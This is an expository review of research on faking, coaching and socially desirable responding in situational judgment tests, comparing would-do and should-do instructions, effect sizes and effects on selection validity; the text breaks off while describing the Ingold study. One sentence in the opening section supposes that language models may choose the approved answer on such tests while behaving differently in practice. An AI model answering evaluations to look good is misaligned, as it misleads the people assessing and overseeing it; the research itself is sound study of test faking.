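# Faking, coaching and social desirability in situational judgment tests

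## What situational judgment tests ask and how scores can be raised

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes a difficult situation from work or study, lists several possible responses, and asks the test taker to choose among them or rate them. Employers use SJTs to screen job applicants, and universities have become interested in using them to supplement grades and ability tests in admissions. The research now spans several disciplines. Kepes, Keener and colleagues analysed 524 documents for *An Integrative, Systematic Review of the Situational Judgment Test Literature* and sorted them into six clusters, including one for the medical sciences and one for personnel selection.

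Whetzel and McDaniel (2009), in *Situational judgment tests*, trace these tests to an 1873 United States civil service examination, which asked prospective trademark examiners how they would handle a bank's request to protect a device on its notes. Candidates had to give their own answers. The first widely used test to offer a list of responses was probably part of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test in the 1920s. Modern interest dates from 1990, when the psychologists Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter tried using written scenarios to select entry-level managers.

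SJTs are appealing partly because their scores predict outcomes such as job performance. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Whetzel and McDaniel summarise covered 24,756 people and found an average correlation of 0.26 between scores and such outcomes, a measure known as criterion-related validity. SJTs also tend to show smaller score gaps between ethnic groups than cognitive ability tests do. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from people who already held the job and had little reason to adjust their answers to look good, whereas applicants have a strong reason to do so. The concern has since extended to language models. Their developers train them to be helpful and inoffensive, so they may pick the approved answer even if they would act differently in practice.

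### One item and its key

Peeters and Lievens (2005), in *Situational judgment tests and their predictiveness of college students' success*, gave Belgian psychology students a 23-item SJT about student life. In one item, a student faces so many assignments and so much exam reading that catching up looks impossible. The options, in paraphrase, are:

- (a) rank the tasks, break each one into steps and work through them in order;
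- (b) settle on what is realistic, finish that and leave the rest undone;
- (c) explain the problem to the professors and ask for later deadlines;
- (d) spend a day out with friends, then go back to working hard.

The best answer is (a) because a panel agreed on it. This was a modest panel of ten first-year graduate students, on average 23 years old, whom Peeters and Lievens counted as experts because they had completed their undergraduate studies. Each student first worked alone, marking the most and least effective options for every item. The students then met to compare their choices, and discussed any item on which fewer than 80% agreed until they settled it. The agreed answers make up the scoring key.

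A test taker earns one point for choosing the experts' best option, loses one for choosing their worst, and gets zero for either of the other two, so total scores can range from –23 to +23. Someone who would honestly pick a zero-point option on five items gains five points by switching to the best option on each. The format does not prevent this. Peeters and Lievens point out that an SJT only requires people to choose a listed response, whereas an assessment centre (a set of live exercises under observation) requires them to act out their response.

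Other SJTs, described in a volume from National Academies Press, ask for the best and worst options or for a rating of every option from 1 to 5, with a key that may come from experts or from the consensus of the test takers. The choice between those two keys can matter little. On a test of military leadership that Whetzel and McDaniel discuss, the average ratings of 355 West Point cadets with no military experience correlated 0.96 with those of 50 lieutenant colonels who averaged 18 years of it. Averaging cancels out much individual error, so a single cadet's ratings may still differ widely from the experts'. Even so, the cadets as a group reproduced the experts' key almost exactly, which suggests that the approved answers to such items are close to common knowledge.

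Krokos and colleagues, whose work Whetzel and McDaniel also review, pointed out that when experts must reach consensus, the items that survive tend to be those with a transparent best answer. They instead tried empirical keys, which give weight to the options that high performers choose more often than low performers do, so an obvious answer that everyone picks earns no credit. The trial was small, with three scenarios and 75 people in the sample used to check the results, where only one of the empirical keys predicted performance.

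### What one should do and what one would do

The item about the overloaded student asks what the test taker would do. Questions like this use behavioural-tendency instructions, which ask people to report their own most likely conduct. A test developer could keep the situation and all four options but use knowledge instructions, which ask which response is best or what one should do. McDaniel and Nguyen drew this distinction in a 2001 review of SJTs, and much of the later research on faking relies on it.

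Suppose a student knows that planning is the best course but usually goes out with friends when she is under pressure. Her honest answer to the would-do question is (d). If a university place depends on her score, she can choose (a) instead by misreporting her habits, and no examiner can check. Her honest answer to the should-do question is already (a), so she has nothing to gain by lying.

The example rests on the psychologist Lee Cronbach's distinction between maximal and typical performance. An arithmetic test measures maximal performance, because everybody tries to do well and wanting a high score does not supply the answer to a sum. A personality questionnaire is meant to measure typical performance, what a person ordinarily does, and wanting a high score can directly change the answers. Whetzel and McDaniel classify SJTs with knowledge instructions as tests of maximal performance. They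 reason that honest and faking respondents then have the same motivation, and that faking should not be possible. It follows from McDaniel and Nguyen's distinction that telling people to make a good impression should raise their scores on would-do questions and leave their scores on should-do questions roughly unchanged.

Some indirect evidence is consistent with the idea that knowledge instructions make an SJT more like an ability test. If they do, scores should correlate more with cognitive ability and less with personality. McDaniel and colleagues tested this in 2007 by pooling studies that had given the same items under both instructions. The correlation with cognitive ability was 0.28 under knowledge instructions and 0.17 under behavioural-tendency instructions. The correlation with conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and dependable, was 0.21 under knowledge instructions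 and 0.33 under behavioural-tendency instructions. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but with a correlation of only 0.28 with cognitive ability, an SJT with knowledge instructions is still very different from an arithmetic test.

The reasoning also has two gaps. First, the best response to an overloaded week is decided by a panel, whereas the answer to a sum doesn't depend on what the examiners think. A student who sincerely believes in asking for extensions may guess that the examiners prefer planning and mark (a) against her own judgment, which distorts her answer to a knowledge question. Second, applicants who are asked what they would do may answer with what they should do. If most of them do so, the two instructions will produce much the same scores in the settings where the difference was supposed to help.

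### Faking, social desirability, coaching and practice

Applicants may choose option (a) for several reasons, only one of which is dishonest. An applicant who knows she would go out with friends, but marks (a) to get in, is faking, which Peeters and Lievens define as consciously distorting responses in order to score well. Another marks (a) because he likes to think of himself as organised and has never compared that belief with his record. This is socially desirable responding, the broader tendency to give answers that others approve of, and it need not involve any intent to deceive. A third applicant has learned how the test makers think from a preparation course. This is coaching, which covers any instruction or practice meant to raise a score, paid or free. A candidate who failed last year may also do better simply because he has seen the test before, which psychologists call a retest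 effect.

Researchers have often confused social desirability with faking. They commonly give applicants a social desirability scale, a set of questions on which very virtuous answers arouse suspicion, and treat the high scorers as fakers. Peeters and Lievens reject this interpretation. According to the work they cite, such scales pick up real differences in personality, and using them to correct test scores lowers validity. The method also penalises people who really are as conscientious as they claim.

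Coaching and retesting are also hard to separate in practice, because candidates often take a course between their first and second attempts. Lievens, Buyse and Sackett found that medical school applicants who retook the SJT scored about a third of a standard deviation higher the second time, compared with a gain of about half a standard deviation on the cognitive ability test. A coached candidate who gains that much on a second SJT may have improved equally without coaching, so a study of coaching needs uncoached repeaters for comparison. The repeaters' SJT scores predicted later performance no worse than first-time candidates' scores did, which Whetzel and McDaniel take as a sign that some of the improvement was genuine.

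Whether coaching can produce genuine improvement depends on what an SJT measures. Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, argue that SJTs largely measure knowledge about which traits are worth expressing. People who believe that agreeable actions work better than disagreeable ones, for example, will rate the agreeable options as more effective. They say people form such beliefs through upbringing, schooling and temperament, well before any particular job, and can also learn them from others. Good coaching might therefore increase a candidate's knowledge, although a person can know that helpful actions are effective without being helpful.

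Lievens and Motowidlo cite an experiment in which Krumm and colleagues deleted the situation from every item of a teamwork SJT and showed people only the response options. For 71% of the items, just as many people answered correctly as when the situation was included. Even on items about pilots' judgment, people could solve 43% without reading the situation. People can evidently answer many items from a general sense of which conduct meets with approval, and Lievens and Motowidlo note that the knowledge they describe resembles social desirability. They also allow that SJTs written to measure this knowledge more purely might be easier to fake and to coach.

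### Can people fake, and do they?

To compare gains across tests with different scales, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean). Suppose people who answer honestly average 12 points on an SJT, people who try to impress average 14, and the standard deviation is 4. Then d is (14 – 12) / 4, or 0.5. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person trying to impress outscores about 69% of the honest group. If the pass mark is set so that 25% of honest respondents pass, about 43% of the people trying to impress would pass.

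Most experiments on faking use instructed faking, in which researchers tell some participants to answer honestly and others to make the best impression they can, or give the same participants both instructions in turn. The difference between the conditions shows roughly how much people can raise their scores when told to, but not how much applicants actually raise theirs. To study that, researchers compare real applicants with people who have less at stake, such as current employees.

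Personality questionnaires have been studied longest on both questions, and they provide the benchmarks for SJTs. Peeters and Lievens cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Ones and colleagues in which instructed faking raised scores on personality and similar measures by nearly half a standard deviation. A later meta-analysis by Edens and Arthur (2000) found an increase of 0.73. In Peeters and Lievens's own study, instructions to fake raised SJT scores by 0.89, which they describe as comparable with personality measures. Half to one standard deviation is therefore a fair summary of how much people can raise their scores when told to. Real-life motives had a much smaller effect. Edens and Arthur found a d of 0.30 across studies of real-life distortion, and only 0.17 in comparisons of job applicants with current employees.

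The field effects also depend on the trait. In *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, which pooled 33 studies, applicants scored higher than non-applicants by 0.45 on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but by only 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. For some jobs, including sales, the ranking of traits by the size of this difference changed considerably. Applicants seem to inflate their scores most on the traits they think the job requires, so an average over all traits will understate the inflation on those traits.

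In field comparisons, unlike experiments with random assignment, applicants and current employees may differ in more than motive. Employees have already passed a hiring process. If that process favoured conscientious people, employees really are more conscientious than the applicant pool, and the gap between the groups understates how much applicants fake. Group averages also don't show how faking is distributed among applicants. A d of 0.17 could mean that every applicant exaggerates slightly, or that about one in six exaggerates by a full standard deviation while the rest answer honestly. The second case would be far more troubling for an employer who hires the top scorers.

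Following individuals avoids both difficulties. In *Do applicants fake?*, a researcher contacted people who had applied for a job and asked them to complete the same personality measure again, this time honestly. A significant number had faked as applicants. Peeters and Lievens list field studies on both sides of the wider dispute. Some reported that applicants do not fake or that their faking does not reduce validity, while others reported that applicants do fake and that this reduces validity. Peeters and Lievens also cite two studies in which faking significantly affected who was hired.

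## The same people answering honestly and answering to impress

In *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel (2005) tested whether would-do questions are easier to fake than should-do questions, a distinction McDaniel and Nguyen had drawn four years earlier. They had students take one SJT twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for a job. One earlier study had found that people could fake a would-do SJT and another had found that they could not, but nobody had examined whether the instructions made a difference.

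When people take a test twice, their first attempt may affect their second. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had about half of the students answer honestly first and the other half fake first. On the should-do questions, the result depended on the order.

### Four answers to every item

The final sample was 203 students at two public universities in the south-eastern United States, who took part for course credit and were 25 years old on average. Nguyen and colleagues had excluded 25 people whose answers to a check suggested they had not followed the instructions, and 18 whose records were incomplete or unmatched.

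The SJT had 31 situations from ordinary working life, each with five possible actions. In one, a colleague on the morning shift does less than a fair share of the work, which leaves too much for the afternoon. The test taker can ask the boss to deal with it, demand more work from the colleague, do less, arrange a friendly meeting to divide the tasks, or ask for a different colleague. Students first marked the best and worst actions (knowledge instructions), then the actions they would be most and least likely to take (behavioural-tendency instructions). Since the situations and options were identical, a difference between the two scores should reflect the question asked.

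In the honest condition, Nguyen and colleagues asked students to answer truthfully even where the truth was unflattering. In the faking condition, they asked students to imagine applying for a customer service job, such as bank teller, and to answer in whatever way would best guarantee getting it. They told everyone that the answers were for research only, so nobody had anything real to gain. The mean scores were as follows.

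| Group | Condition | Should-do score | Would-do score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest first (99 students) | Honest, first sitting | 20.72 | 14.38 |
| Honest first (99 students) | Faking, second sitting | 18.87 | 16.67 |
| Faking first (104 students) | Faking, first sitting | 20.96 | 14.06 |
| Faking first (104 students) | Honest, second sitting | 18.50 | 13.03 |

As predicted, would-do scores were higher when students faked. Students who answered honestly first scored 2.29 points higher when faking, an effect of 0.34, and those who faked first scored 1.03 points higher when faking, an effect of 0.15. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. Both effects are much smaller than the 0.89 that Peeters and Lievens found.

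Both groups had higher should-do scores at the first sitting, whether they were answering honestly or faking. Students who answered honestly first scored 1.85 points lower when they then tried to impress, an effect of –0.34. Students who faked first scored 2.46 points higher when faking than when answering honestly, an effect of 0.45.

Comparing the two groups separates the effect of faking from the effect of taking the test again. If faking adds *f* points and scores change by *s* from the first sitting to the second, and both are the same in the two groups, then the faked score minus the honest score is *f* + *s* for students who faked second and *f* – *s* for students who faked first. On the should-do questions, *f* + *s* = –1.85 and *f* – *s* = 2.46, which gives *f* = 0.3 and *s* = –2.2. On the would-do questions, *f* = 1.7 and *s* = 0.6. Faking therefore added almost nothing to should-do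 scores, while taking the test a second time lowered them by about two points.

### Did the students do their best the first time?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that everyone tried their hardest on the should-do questions at the first sitting, because honest students had no reason to hide what they knew and those who were faking wanted to show it. When asked to repeat the task under a different instruction, the students apparently felt that they ought to change something, and since they had already given their best answers, most changes were for the worse. If so, a should-do score is about as high as the applicant can make it, whether or not they want to fake.

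Several features of the data fit this explanation. The two groups' first-sitting averages were nearly identical, at 20.72 and 20.96, even though one group was answering honestly and the other was faking. The standard deviation rose from 4.96 in both groups at the first sitting to about 5.9 in both at the second, as one would expect if some students changed many good answers and others changed few. The correlation between should-do scores and cognitive ability also fell, from 0.56 to 0.41 in the group that began honestly and from 0.45 to 0.37 in the group that began by faking.

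Tired or bored students might produce a similar pattern. Each sitting involved 124 SJT answers and then a 50-item personality questionnaire. But tiredness should have lowered would-do scores too, and by the calculation above those rose slightly at the second sitting. Nguyen and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they did not ask students afterwards how they had changed their answers. Asking them could have distinguished students who altered good answers on purpose from those who had stopped paying attention.

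The results from the first sitting, however, don't support the other half of the prediction, that would-do questions are easy to fake. On those questions, students who faked at the first sitting averaged 14.06 and honest students averaged 14.38, so the instruction to fake had no visible effect. Chance may have hidden a small effect, because the honest-first group scored about two points higher on the cognitive ability test, and with roughly 100 people in each group a true effect of 0.2 or 0.3 could go unnoticed. Chance could not have hidden an effect as large as the 0.89 that Peeters and Lievens found, also by comparing separate groups who each answered once.

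Familiarity may explain part of the discrepancy. Peeters and Lievens asked students about student life, where they could easily guess what a university would like to hear, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked students to impress an employer hiring a bank teller. Question order may also have contributed, because Nguyen and colleagues had students mark the best action just before answering the would-do question. They argue that this order did little harm, since the should-do answer always came first and the later question couldn't affect it. That holds for the should-do results, but a student who has just been asked for the best action may well assume that the next question calls for a different answer.

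If first-time fakers gained nothing, the overall would-do effect must come largely from students who had already taken the test. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that taking the test once made people better at faking, and the correlations between should-do and would-do scores support this. Among students who answered honestly first, the two scores correlated 0.48 at the honest sitting and 0.76 when they came back to fake, so they had evidently begun to base their would-do answers on what they thought was best. Among students who faked at the first sitting, the correlation was only 0.40.

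A later experiment, reported in George's master's thesis *Fake It to Make It* (Texas A&M University, 2020), avoided order effects by testing each person once. George recruited working adults online, randomly assigned them to answer honestly or to fake, and analysed the answers of 583. Some of them took two short SJTs, one measuring agreeableness and the other conscientiousness, and judged how effective each response was, which makes these should-do tests. Faking raised the agreeableness score by 0.10 and the conscientiousness score by 0.01. George excluded 148 of the 395 people in the faking condition and 51 of the 387 in the honest condition because they could not say afterwards which instructions they had received. This probably left the faking group more attentive than the honest group, which would tend to exaggerate a faking effect. The near-zero results are therefore good evidence that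 people gain little by faking a should-do SJT at the first attempt.

### Asking what others would do

In *False consensus in situational judgment tests*, Oostrom, Köbis and colleagues (2017) tried a third instruction, which asked people what others would do. They relied on the false consensus effect, the well-established tendency to assume that most people think and behave as we do. A student who would go out with friends in an overloaded week will tend to expect other students to do the same, and can say so without admitting that they would do it themselves. In four studies with 882 participants in total, the researchers confirmed that people show this bias when answering SJTs, and found that the resulting scores were related to similar traits and to people's actual behaviour.

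*Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* (De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2019) lists the faking effects from this work, which compared the same people under both conditions in a laboratory. Faking raised scores by 0.92 when the test asked what people would do, by 0.71 when it asked what they should do and by 0.65 when it asked what others would do. Oostrom and colleagues hoped for this ranking, but 0.65 is still a large effect, and the new question about others was barely harder to fake than the should-do question. Applicants who guess that an employer likes people with a good opinion of their colleagues can fake it by saying that others would do the right thing.

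The figure of 0.71 is an average of two very different results. De Leng and colleagues report an effect of 0.11 among people who answered honestly first and 1.31 among people who faked first. The average therefore may not contradict Nguyen and colleagues, who found almost no average effect on should-do questions.

The should-do results of the two experiments show the same pattern. People who first name the best answers honestly gain little or nothing when told to fake, while people who fake first score much lower when told to be honest. That drop is hard to explain if everybody takes the should-do question literally, since an honest person and a faker should name the same best answer. Perhaps people who have just been faking take "now be honest" as a request to say what they would really do, in which case the 1.31 mostly measures how far they marked themselves down at the second sitting.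 But the fakers may really have outscored honest first-time test takers, and the honest-first group might have gained more if second sittings did not tend to lower scores. Comparing first sittings would decide between these explanations. In the 2005 experiment and in George's, that comparison showed little or no faking.

Order affected answers to would-do questions less consistently. Nguyen and colleagues found the larger effect among students who answered honestly first, whereas Oostrom and colleagues found it among people who faked first (1.09, compared with 0.82). No simple rule about practice or fatigue will explain both results. Both of Oostrom's would-do effects are also more than twice as large as either of Nguyen's, so one experiment on one SJT is a poor basis for predicting how far people can fake another.

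### What the fakers left unused

In the 2005 experiment, students who answered honestly first averaged 20.72 on the should-do questions and 14.38 on the would-do questions. When they faked, their would-do average rose to 16.67, closing just over a third of the 6.34-point gap. Faking would have closed the whole gap if every student had given the action they thought best as the one they would most likely take.

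The students who faked first left even more of their knowledge unused. In a single sitting, on the same items, they averaged 20.96 for what one should do and 14.06 for what they would do. Although they had been told to do whatever would get them the job, and had just marked the action they considered best, they often said they would probably do something else. Ignorance of the key cannot explain this, because their should-do answers show that they knew much of it.

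The layout may be partly responsible, because students who had both answer sheets in view could easily conclude that the researchers wanted two different answers. Low motivation is another possible cause, since Nguyen and colleagues offered no reward for faking well. Some students may also have worried that claiming always to take the ideal course would sound false. An experiment by Lievens and Peeters (2008), which De Leng and colleagues summarise, is consistent with that worry. Students had to explain their choices on some items, and on items about familiar situations this reduced the faking effect from 1.04 to 0.61. People seem to exaggerate less when they have to support a claim, although writing an explanation may simply have left them less attention for faking.

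Real applicants answer only one kind of question, have something at stake, and may make fuller use of what they know. In *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009) randomly assigned 2,184 medical school candidates to one of two response instructions and did not find the differences seen in low-stakes research.

The students also varied widely in how much they faked. Among those who answered honestly first, the average gain on the would-do questions was 0.34 standard deviations, but individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.91. About half of that variation was measurement error, based on the reliability Nguyen and colleagues report. If true gains followed a bell curve, roughly three students in ten gained nothing or lost points by faking, while about one in six gained a full standard deviation or more.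 Students who inflated one measure also tended to inflate others. The typical correlation between gains across the would-do SJT and the five personality scales was 0.33, so faking is partly a characteristic of the person.

### Compared with personality questionnaires

After each round of the SJT, the students in the 2005 experiment also completed a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits into which psychologists commonly divide personality. They rated how accurately each of 50 short statements, ten for each trait, described them. The faking effects were as follows, with the would-do SJT included for comparison.

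| Measure | Honest first | Faking first |
|---|---|---|
| Would-do SJT | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Openness | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Emotional stability | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Averaged over both orders, students faked the SJT significantly less than the scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The differences between the SJT and the scales for openness and agreeableness were too small to be sure of. Part of the SJT's advantage reflects measurement error in its scores. After Nguyen and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the SJT effect rose from 0.24 to 0.36, while the effects for the five traits ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The SJT effect was still the smallest, but by a smaller proportion.

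This comparison is between a test of general work judgment and scales that each measure a single trait. In *Sweet little lies*, Kasten, Freund and Staufenbiel (2020) made a fairer comparison, between an SJT designed to measure conscientiousness and the conscientiousness scale of the NEO-FFI, a standard personality questionnaire. In their first study, 137 people answered both honestly and with instructions to fake. In the second, they divided 602 people into an honest group and a faking group. In both studies, people asked to fake were told to present themselves favourably to maximise their chances of being hired.

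George reports that in the first study, where the same people answered twice, faking raised scores by 0.78 standard deviations on the SJT and 1.71 on the questionnaire. In the second study, where separate groups each answered once, the effects were 0.66 and 1.14. If scores follow a bell curve, the average faker in the second study outscored about 75% of honest respondents on the SJT and about 87% on the questionnaire. Research on personality questionnaires also finds smaller effects with separate groups, as people who have already answered honestly know where they can improve. Faking raised SJT scores less than questionnaire scores under both designs, so the SJT's advantage does not depend on testing people twice. But the SJT is still far from immune to faking, since people could raise their scores on it by two thirds of a standard deviation.

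Questionnaires are probably easier to fake because each statement points in an obvious direction. Someone asked whether they finish what they start can see which end of the scale looks good and simply choose it. In an SJT, several responses may look respectable, and the faker has to work out which of them score well. Kasten and colleagues found signs of this difference when they used a statistical model that sorts people by how they use a response scale. People used the scale very differently on the two measures, and their style of faking predicted how much they faked.

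The contrast was even sharper in George's experiment, which also used questionnaires to measure the same two traits as the SJTs. Faking raised questionnaire scores by 0.70 for agreeableness and 0.86 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.10 and 0.01 on the SJTs. The SJT's response format also mattered a little. The effects were 0.26 and 0.22 among people who rated each response from 1 to 5, and –0.02 and –0.22 among those who ranked the four responses without ties, although only the difference for conscientiousness was statistically significant. George gave credit only for answers that matched the key, so rating every decent option as highly as possible could lower an SJT score, whereas the same habit would have produced a nearly perfect score on a questionnaire.

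The effects in George's and Kasten's SJTs range from about zero to 0.78, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between SJTs and questionnaires. Presenting people with situations therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to faking. The question asked, the transparency of the options and the scoring rule all seem to affect that resistance, but none of these experiments varied all three.

If people must work out which answers score well, cleverer people should be better at faking an SJT. In the first study by Kasten and colleagues, cognitive ability alone explained how much people faked on the SJT, whereas faking on the questionnaire also depended on personality traits. But in the 2005 experiment, cognitive ability correlated only 0.06 with how much students gained on the would-do SJT. In George's results, ability correlated with SJT scores about as strongly in the honest group (0.38 to 0.47) as in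 the faking group (0.34 to 0.55). Its correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.43 in the honest group and from 0.33 to 0.69 in the faking group. Inattention may have inflated some of these figures, because online participants who click at random do badly on an ability test and also look less conscientious than people trying to impress.

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring faking by the size of the gain. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The "g" in Faking*, point out that researchers usually study how far scores move and rarely how good people are at faking. They treat faking as a skill, the ability to produce the personality profile that best suits a given job, and expect it to depend on cognitive ability. Someone with this skill can still gain little, because in the 2005 experiment students with higher ability already had higher would-do scores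 when they answered honestly, which left them less room to improve. Cleverer students could therefore be better fakers even if the correlation between ability and gain is near zero. If they are, a faked SJT score partly measures cognitive ability, and Nguyen and colleagues note that faking could then even improve predictions of performance in work that depends on that ability.

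## What faking does to selection and to prediction

The university gave Peeters and Lievens access to their students' grades, so they could check whether SJT scores still predicted grades when students faked. Earlier unpublished experiments on faking SJTs had tested only whether scores rose.

The participants were 293 second-year psychology students, about four fifths of them women. They took a 36-item test of abstract reasoning, then a Big Five questionnaire, and finally the 23-item SJT about student life. For the SJT, Peeters and Lievens randomly assigned 138 students to say honestly what they would do and 153 to imagine a college admission exam and pick the answers that would make the best impression. The instructions for the other two measures were the same for everyone. Grades were averaged over the first two years of study, so students had earned some of them before they took the SJT.

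| | Honest group | Faking group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SJT score | 11.30 | 15.05 |
| Standard deviation | 4.27 | 3.37 |
| Correlation with grades | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with conscientiousness | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with cognitive ability | 0.06 | –0.05 |
| Variance in grades explained beyond ability and personality | 5.1% | 0.3% |

### Who would get a place

Faking raised the average score by 3.75 points, equivalent to each student switching from a zero-point option to the best one on nearly four of the 23 items. The published effect size is 0.89, but the usual calculation, which divides by the pooled standard deviation within the two groups (3.82), gives a d of about 0.98. The reported t value of 8.36 implies the same. Peeters and Lievens may have divided by the standard deviation of all the scores combined, which gives 0.88. That standard deviation is larger because it includes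 the difference between the groups.

Peeters and Lievens looked at the top quarter of scores, 16 points or more, to see how faking would affect admissions. Fakers made up 76% of the students in that quarter, compared with 53% of the whole sample, so a faker was nearly three times as likely as an honest student to score that high. In the bottom quarter, 69% of the students were honest.

A real applicant pool might contain far fewer fakers. If one applicant in ten faked and the success rates stayed the same, fakers would make up about a quarter of those scoring 16 or more. Each faker would still be nearly three times as likely as an honest applicant to reach that score.

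### Why faked scores predicted grades less well

In the honest group, SJT scores correlated 0.33 with grades, slightly higher than the whole-sample correlations for the reasoning test (0.26) and conscientiousness (0.28). In the faking group, the correlation between SJT scores and grades was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

Faking that raises everyone's score by the same amount does not weaken prediction, because a correlation depends on where people stand relative to one another. Suppose three students would score 8, 12 and 16 if they answered honestly, and their grades rise in the same order. If each gains four points by faking, they score 12, 16 and 20, and the test predicts their grades as well as before. If the first gains eight points, the second four and the third none, all three score 16, and their scores no longer help predict which of them will get higher grades.

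The results resemble the second case. Because Peeters and Lievens assigned students at random, the honest group's scores show roughly how the faking group would have scored if honest. If *H* is a student's honest score and *G* is the gain from faking, the variance of the faked scores is Var(*H*) + Var(*G*) + 2Cov(*H*, *G*). Faked scores varied less than honest ones, which is possible only if the covariance is negative, so students with low honest scores tended to gain more.

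The same reasoning applies to grades. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of the SJT scores gives the difference in SJT points associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in grades. This was 1.4 points in the honest group and 0.3 in the faking group, so students with better grades gained less from faking, by about 1.1 points for each standard deviation in grades.

Peeters and Lievens considered whether the correlation fell simply because the faked scores were bunched together. The standard correction for a restricted range is *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² – 1)), where *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 1.27. This correction raises the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.11, so bunching explains little of the drop. Less consistent answering doesn't explain much either. The SJT's internal consistency (how well its items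 agree with one another) fell from 0.62 to 0.48, but by the usual formula that alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.29.

Faking should harm prediction less when only some applicants do it. Combining the two groups into one applicant pool gives a correlation with grades of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for honest responses alone. If every faker had gained exactly 3.75 points, the combined correlation would have been about 0.30, so most of the harm to prediction came from fakers gaining different amounts. Even with equal gains, though, honest applicants would lose places to fakers.

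A university that already uses other tests also needs to know how much the SJT adds to them. In the honest group, cognitive ability explained 2.4% of the variance in grades, personality a further 8.7%, and the SJT another 5.1%. In the faking group, the SJT added only 0.3%, so it would have barely improved predictions based on the other two measures.

The size of the drop is much less certain than its direction. The difference between 0.33 and 0.09 is only just statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.45. The regressions also show how much two groups of this size can differ by chance. Cognitive ability explained 2.4% of the variance in grades in the honest group and 9.1% in the faking group, although nobody had been told to fake the ability test.

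### Personality, ability and ease of faking

Peeters and Lievens suspected that their SJT was easy to fake because it mainly reflected personality. An SJT that draws heavily on cognitive ability should be harder to fake. Their test correlated only 0.06 with cognitive ability when students answered honestly, but 0.48 with conscientiousness, 0.28 with openness, 0.26 with agreeableness and 0.20 with extraversion.

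Faking removed most of this information about personality. The correlation with conscientiousness fell to 0.18, and those with the other three traits fell to almost nothing. Since conscientious students got better grades, this loss helps explain why the faked scores predicted grades so poorly. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the honest SJT scores also predicted differences in grades that the personality questionnaire did not.

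Faked SJT scores correlated –0.05 with cognitive ability, so faking did not turn the SJT into an ability test. The correlation is also evidence against clever students being better at faking, but this evidence is limited because psychology students probably vary less in ability than the general population.

Peeters and Lievens' SJT reflected personality and was easy to fake, but a single test is not enough to tell whether the first property causes the second, so they compared the items within it. For each item, they calculated how much faking raised the score and how strongly the item correlated with cognitive ability. If a closer link to cognitive ability makes an item harder to fake, the two figures should correlate negatively. The correlation was positive (0.26), but with only 23 items it would have had to reach about 0.41 to be significant.

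This was a weak test, because none of the items correlated significantly with ability and there was little variation. A better test would compare whole SJTs. In a 2001 meta-analysis that Peeters and Lievens cite, correlations between SJTs and cognitive ability averaged 0.46 and mostly ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, so suitable SJTs exist.

### Asking people for their reasons

Lievens and Peeters (2008), in *Impact of elaboration on responding to situational judgment test items*, tried to reduce faking by making people justify their answers. They reasoned that writing an explanation prompts people to recall what they did in similar situations, including things that don't flatter them. This should work only if people have been in such situations, so the researchers asked 30 psychology students how familiar they were with each situation in the earlier SJT, and kept the eight most and eight least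 familiar items.

The main experiment involved 247 students, mostly from law, economics and the social sciences. Lievens and Peeters told some to answer honestly and others to fake, and asked about half of each group to write a short reason for every choice. Those who gave reasons wrote about 18 words per item.

Giving reasons reduced the faking effect only on familiar items, from 1.04 to 0.61. As in the 2005 experiment, the published figures are lower than the usual calculation gives. The reported means and standard deviations imply effects of about 1.21 and 0.64, so the reduction may be somewhat larger than published.

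On the familiar items, the gap narrowed partly because fakers exaggerated less, but nearly half of the narrowing came from honest students giving more of the approved answers. Fakers who gave reasons averaged 5.41 points, compared with 5.97 for those who did not. Honest students who gave reasons averaged 4.17, compared with 3.69. Neither change is large enough on its own to rule out chance, but the rise among honest students does not fit the idea that writing reasons brings unflattering memories to mind. Perhaps they thought harder about the situation, or preferred an answer that was easy to defend.

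Lievens and Peeters also calculated who would be selected on the familiar items. If a university admitted the top fifth, fakers would take 85% of the places when students did not have to give reasons for their answers and 68% when they did. This comparison overstates the benefit of asking for reasons, because many students tie on a test of only eight items and the two percentages come from different pass marks, 7 points without reasons and 6 with them. At a pass mark of 6 in both conditions, fakers would take 78% of the places without reasons and 68% with them.

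Lievens and Peeters did not test whether asking for reasons makes scores better predictors. They warn that it might not, since telling applicants that fakers will be caught has sometimes lowered validity, possibly because applicants overcorrect. They also see little use for the method in college admissions, where applicants have not yet faced many of the situations. It seems better suited to experienced job seekers or to professional licensing.

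### Is faking a useful skill?

Some psychologists doubt that faking harms selection at all. *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* recounts that, in the dispute over personality tests, they have called the worry about social desirability a "red herring". The view most favourable to faking is that working out what an employer wants, and presenting oneself that way, is a social skill that also helps at work. If so, the people who gain most from faking would tend to be the better workers, and their larger gains would improve prediction.

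Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2015), in *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation*, found some support for this. They recruited 92 master's and doctoral students in Switzerland who were employed or recently had been, and put them through a simulated selection for a management traineeship. To encourage effort, they offered a prize of about €65 for the best performance. Participants completed three personality scales as applicants and later completed them again honestly, for research only. Ingold and colleagues measured faking as the difference between the two scores and asked supervisors to rate the participants' job performance.

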